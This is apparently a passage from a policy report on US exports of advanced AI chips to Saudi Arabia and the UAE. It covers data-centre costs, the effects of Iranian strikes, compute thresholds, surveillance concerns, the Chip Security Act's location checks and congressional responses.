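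Cheap energy is a weak reason to build AI data centres in the Gulf. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that the total cost of a 100-megawatt data centre would be about the same in the UAE and the United States. Chips and servers make up most of that cost, and their prices vary little between countries. Gulf power is cheap mainly by European standards. The Next Web puts the Gulf's pre-war industrial price at around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. American industry pays roughly $0.08 or $0.09 on average.

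Speed is a better argument for building in the Gulf. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. A year's delay reduces the lifetime value of an American site by about $550 million, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Before the war, a large project took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, partly because Emirati officials can order state utilities to put AI first. The shorter build time helped give the UAE a 3.5% advantage in lifetime value. That advantage is small, and AMD's late start in Saudi Arabia suggests that the kingdom may not build as quickly.

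The location also matters less than Soliman suggests. He estimates that a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the American east coast. A language model often takes several seconds to write an answer, so few users would notice a difference of about a tenth of a second. The difference would matter more for live speech or controlling machines, but a data centre in Mumbai would respond to Indian users even faster.

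The Gulf's most useful contribution may be capital, which can help the United States without any chips leaving the country. G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

### What the Iran war changed

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Its servers in both countries were still offline in July, when a ceasefire collapsed and Iranian missiles struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again, according to Just Security.

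CSIS judges that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia less fiercely than the UAE. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, with none in Saudi Arabia. No strike on a Saudi data centre appears to have been publicly reported. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that on the August day when AMD's systems went live, AWS still planned to launch its own Saudi cloud project in 2026. The known effects on HUMAIN are indirect, such as late shipments and more expensive insurance.

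Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how such costs would affect returns in the UAE. In their milder scenario, the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital invested. The UAE's advantage then disappears, and its returns fall 1.7% below those in the United States. In the more severe scenario, with a one-year delay, a 20% rise in building costs and a 1% premium, returns fall 7.8% below the US level.

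Those premiums may be too low. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value. An operator that paid this rate on the full value of its chips would do much worse than in either scenario. However, it might insure only part of the site, and rates may have fallen since.

Soliman replies that the Gulf's advantages have survived and that its air defences worked. By early May they had stopped about 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of 5,208 drones. But about 400 still got through, and a data centre is a large, fixed target. CSIS adds that AWS was processing targeting data for the American military on the same infrastructure that served Gulf banks. American computing in the region may therefore attract attacks as well as help build closer ties.

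### Sales and investment

The chip companies argue for exports on commercial grounds. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that revenue lost to export controls in China could have paid for jobs and innovation in the United States. The same reasoning applies to the Gulf. AMD also stands to gain as the smaller competitor, because a large customer like HUMAIN gives programmers more reason to support its chips.

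The AMD deal is small compared with American demand, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. AMD and HUMAIN's $10 billion averages $2 billion a year, or 0.3% of that spending, and some of the $10 billion may be AMD's own money.

How much the United States gains from Gulf sales depends on whether chip production or electricity is the main limit on computing. If it is chip production, a chip sold to HUMAIN is one that an American customer would have bought, and the United States gains little. If it is electricity, HUMAIN can use chips that American buyers lack the power to run. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", which supports the case for the sales, but that could change within the life of a five-year plan.

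The Commerce Department has also used chip approvals to seek investment in the United States. According to Just Security, it reportedly approved chip exports to the UAE in 2025 only after pressing the country to honour its investment pledges. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that such pledges often include projects already under way and tend to turn out smaller when examined. A pledge to match each new Gulf data centre with one in the United States would be easier to check than an announced investment total.

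### How much computing power would move abroad?

Critics also fear that the United States will give up part of an industry it now leads. A country that hosts data centres can tax them, set rules for their operators and, in a dispute, threaten to shut them down. How serious the risk is depends on how much computing the Gulf hosts.

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years was a manageable risk to American leadership in advanced AI. They put HUMAIN's first order, for 18,000 Nvidia chips, in that range. Exports of more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build data centres on the scale that leading AI developers use. Exports of more than a million to one company by 2027 could be enough to build the world's largest training cluster.

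The table below compares the AMD plan with these thresholds, starting from Just Security's figure of 35,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts. The lower estimate counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, the ratio Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used for the slightly older GB200. The higher estimate uses 3.4, calculated by putting Epoch AI's performance figure for the B300 into BIS's scoring formula.

| Amount | Chips | H100-equivalents, lower estimate | H100-equivalents, higher estimate |
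|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's November 2025 authorisation (about 100 MW) | 35,000 | 88,000 | 119,000 |
| AMD–HUMAIN plan of May 2025 (500 MW) | 175,000 | 438,000 | 595,000 |
| Joint venture with Cisco (1 GW) | 350,000 | 875,000 | 1.19 million |

"One chip" is ambiguous here because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. Just Security's ratio works out to about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, which fits a single GPU with its share of the servers and cooling, and the 2.5 ratio also fits a single GPU. If Commerce was counting modules, HUMAIN's authorisation covers twice as much computing as the table shows. Using Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt would raise the estimates for the two AMD plans by about 40%.

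The 500-megawatt plan therefore exceeds 400,000 H100-equivalents in total, but the threshold covers only a two-year period. Spread evenly over five years, the plan would add 175,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents every two years. The real pace has been slower. HUMAIN's 13,000 AMD chips for 2026 equal roughly 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. Even if HUMAIN also receives all 35,000 authorised Nvidia chips, its total will stay below half the threshold.

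If the partners install nearly all of the planned gigawatt between mid-2027 and the end of 2030, they will add about 480,000 H100-equivalents every two years on the lower estimate. The figure would probably be higher, because the MI400-series chips they plan to use should deliver much more computing per megawatt than a GB300. HUMAIN's Nvidia purchases would add to that.

By then, however, 400,000 H100-equivalents will be a less significant amount of computing power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 250,000 in December 2025, and Nvidia's output for 2026 is more than fifty times the threshold. On present evidence, the AMD partnership has not moved a significant share of advanced AI abroad. The larger plans could, especially if HUMAIN puts most of the chips on one site. BIS will have to decide on those plans licence by licence.

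### Surveillance and human rights

*Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf governments could use the chips for surveillance, repression or military purposes. Saudi Arabia's record makes this a reasonable fear. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about the government's critics. A state can watch a few dissidents without HUMAIN's data centres, but reading millions of messages with language models takes a great deal of computing, and HUMAIN's AMD systems are well suited to running such models.

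HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco do not appear to have answered this objection publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called critics of the Gulf deals "naïve", but he was responding to fears about American technology reaching China. No published condition on HUMAIN's chips restricts what the Saudi government may do with them.

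## How has Congress responded?

Members of Congress began objecting to the Gulf chip deals on the day AMD and HUMAIN announced theirs. Most worried about China and cited Nvidia and the UAE's G42 as examples, so some of their arguments apply to the AMD–HUMAIN plan better than others.

### The first week

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, warned on 13 May 2025 that chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the UAE could fall into Chinese hands. He supported worldwide adoption of American AI but wanted "strict national security safeguards" and stronger controls in law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia*. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, asked for "verifiable guardrails", Fox News (2025) reported. He cited G42 as an example, having raised concerns about it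 in 2024.

On 16 May, seven Democrats from both chambers warned that America could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it once did for oil (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI*, 2025). They rejected the argument that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, saying that China made too few chips and that its chips were inferior. They accepted sales to trusted companies "in reasonable numbers". Their statement named G42 and Nvidia but not AMD or HUMAIN.

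Three days later, eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, urged Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider the deals. They made five charges and named only one chipmaker, Nvidia.

| Charge | Basis for Saudi Arabia | Basis for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| China's military could train models on the chips | Dealings with Huawei, exercises with Chinese forces, links to Chinese military universities | The same, plus G42's history |
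| American buyers would lose chips | Orders for Nvidia chips already in short supply | The same, with larger orders |
| Data centres would move abroad | HUMAIN's planned sites | A planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi |
| The promised investment is inflated | A $600 billion pledge that the New York Times found to be smaller | A $1.4 trillion pledge |
| Trump gains personally | The senators mentioned Saudi funds, but cited only a letter about an Emirati firm's deal | The Emirati firm MGX used a Trump family company's cryptocurrency |

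Only the charge about investment has its strongest evidence in Saudi Arabia. The charge about shortages was weaker against AMD than against Nvidia because the senators' evidence was a backlog of orders for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It still has some force against AMD, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both companies' top chips.

The administration answered in general terms. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* quoted a National Security Council spokesman as saying that leading in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States* reported that the Commerce and State Departments promised safeguards and said foreign data centres would need US-approved operators. Nvidia replied that the deals would bring in tax revenue and help build AI infrastructure in the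 United States.

Public support in Congress for the Gulf deals is hard to find. The closest support came from Republicans who disliked the AI Diffusion Rule. At a hearing on 8 May 2025, where AMD's Lisa Su testified, Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz welcomed the plan to drop the rule. But he was supporting looser controls in general, and AMD and HUMAIN didn't announce their partnership until five days later.

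### The Chip Security Act

Members of Moolenaar's committee introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. Republican Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, and PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists cosponsors from both parties. The bill's backers were not trying to stop exports, and the July draft in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) opens with the view that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

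Under the bill, Commerce would have to require a way of checking where exported AI chips are, and licence holders would have to report quickly if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone tampered with it. In HUMAIN's case, Commerce already requires this kind of reporting through licence conditions, and the bill would put it into law.

A location check can work on a chip already in a data centre, provided the chip holds a secret key and its software can use it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. China's nearest territory is more than 3,000 kilometres from Riyadh, so a chip there would take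 at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Riyadh. A smuggler could only delay the reply, which would make the chip look farther away.

This method can show that a chip is not in China, but not that it is still in HUMAIN's building. A disconnected chip does not respond, and an inspector then has to find out why. A chip in Riyadh would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it. An amendment by Republican Representative Huizenga (2026) would have Commerce study ways to detect chips that have been "illegally diverted or accessed", which might extend the checks to remote use.

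The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents AMD and Nvidia, objects that the features are "complex, costly, and unproven" and that rushing them could damage trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A foreign government may well suspect that Washington could also switch off a chip that reports its location. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over such suspicions in July 2025, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

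The claim that the technology is unproven has become harder to defend. Nvidia announced its own tracking technology in December 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US audits. This requirement should cover HUMAIN's Nvidia chips but not its AMD ones. It is unclear whether AMD could add location checks to the MI355X through a software update.

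Others think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic" on-site audits as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore choose audits alone, and an operator who knew an audit's date could hide the evidence beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports this reading.

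Commerce would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The wording seems to cover only chips exported or transferred after that point, so the requirement might not apply to HUMAIN's first 13,000 AMD chips or to part of the phase due in 2027.

The bill is close to becoming law. In July 2026, senators included it, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in a package of changes to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The MATCH Act concerns chip-making equipment and has little to do with the Gulf. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the NDAA's chip provisions.

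Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to enter the NDAA. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

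### Bills on remote access, review and American buyers

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The bill mainly concerns China. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to "countries of concern" for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As introduced, the bill applied this review to sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Sales to HUMAIN therefore seem to fall outside the review, unless the final text is broader.

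The remote-access provision, which Republican senator Dave McCormick backs, is more likely to affect HUMAIN. It overlaps with BIS's November rule but would be more permanent, because a later administration could withdraw the rule on its own, whereas only Congress could repeal a law.

The GAIN AI Act would have changed Gulf sales more, by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern, which Warren's office says include the UAE. SIA (2025) called its requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 in its version of the NDAA, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Jim Banks, the act's Republican sponsor, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

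A smaller bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports to BIS, and it passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The rewards could help with violations that no location check would reveal by bringing forward witnesses BIS lacks, such as employees who know which customer is behind a shell company.

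### Reactions to the later approvals

The day after Commerce authorised chips for HUMAIN and G42 in November 2025, Krishnamoorthi called it "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing. He complained that the approval came "without guardrails or meaningful concessions" and went to companies "with deep ties to Beijing" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). Commerce had attached conditions, however, and the ties to Beijing were better documented for G42 than for HUMAIN.

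Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised both countries' human rights records and their relations with China, according to Fox News. He valued the approved chips at about $1 billion. That looks low, since 70,000 chips would cost $2.8 billion at the $40,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes.

Opposition to the July 2026 rule for the UAE centred on Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. On the day Commerce announced the rule, she demanded that Lutnick and BIS's Jeffrey Kessler testify about what she called a "corrupt deal", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

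In her 5 August letter to Lutnick, she cited reports that the administration overruled career staff who feared diversion to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She noted that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She also asked whether BIS planned to add other countries outside those regimes to the group. Saudi Arabia would be an obvious candidate.

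Lutnick has now agreed to testify on 17 December, though mainly about Nvidia and China. Senators want to ask him about reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). He had backed out of an earlier commitment to testify, so on 3 December the committee authorised Scott to subpoena him if he backs out again.

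### The conflict-of-interest charge

Warren called the UAE rule corrupt because of an investment by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the sheikh's representatives agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric had co-founded it in 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove. Warren told the Senate that $187 million of the first payments was reportedly for Trump family companies and $31 million for entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). The stake did not become public until the Wall Street Journal reported it in January 2026.

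MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm linked to the same sheikh, also used World Liberty's USD1 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer can earn interest on the reserves that back the tokens, so a large purchase brings it income.

Trump denied knowing about the sale of the stake, and Warren mocked his denial in her speech. The White House usually answers questions about his businesses by saying that his children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. In February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked Commerce's acting inspector general to investigate. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026) found no evidence in the July rule that the dealings had influenced it, but a regulation would be unlikely to mention such a motive.

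The payments and their timing are good reasons to investigate, but they don't show that the money secured approval for the chips. HUMAIN received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 without any known stake in World Liberty, so other motives were evidently enough for that approval. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which controls HUMAIN, has a different financial link to Trump's family. In 2021, it invested $2 billion in a firm run by his son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The eight senators did not mention this investment in their letter.

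### What Congress can do about a licence

Congress has no simple way to cancel an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves these decisions to the executive branch, and BIS generally doesn't have to notify Congress before it approves a chip sale. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress also can't overturn an executive decision by a vote alone and has to pass a law, which the president can veto. The resolution Warren introduced in February 2026 to condemn the UAE chip sales would have had no legal force even if the Senate had passed it.

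The review in the AI Overwatch Act follows the model of arms sales, where Congress receives notice and has a limited time to object. That process did not stop sales to the Gulf in 2019, when both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

Congress has more power to find out what a licence contains. The 2018 law entitles the chairman or the senior minority member of a responsible committee to request licence information from Commerce. The committee must normally keep it confidential, but members could learn whether the conditions on HUMAIN cover remote access and whether AMD's chips count towards the 35,000. Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress can attach conditions to BIS's budget.

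Democrats will take charge of those committees after winning both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). A net gain of four Senate seats gave them at least 51 of 100 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026), and a count early the next morning put them at 53, including two independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). Republicans keep both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Warren is then in line to lead the Banking Committee, where she could call the hearings she has so far had to request.

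A new Democratic majority will not be enough to reverse an approval that Trump wants to keep, because he could veto the measure. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Democrats held about 258 House seats and 53 Senate seats, they would need about 32 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators to join them. Many Republicans have backed chip tracking and limits on sales to China, but there is little sign that they would vote to undo the Gulf approvals.
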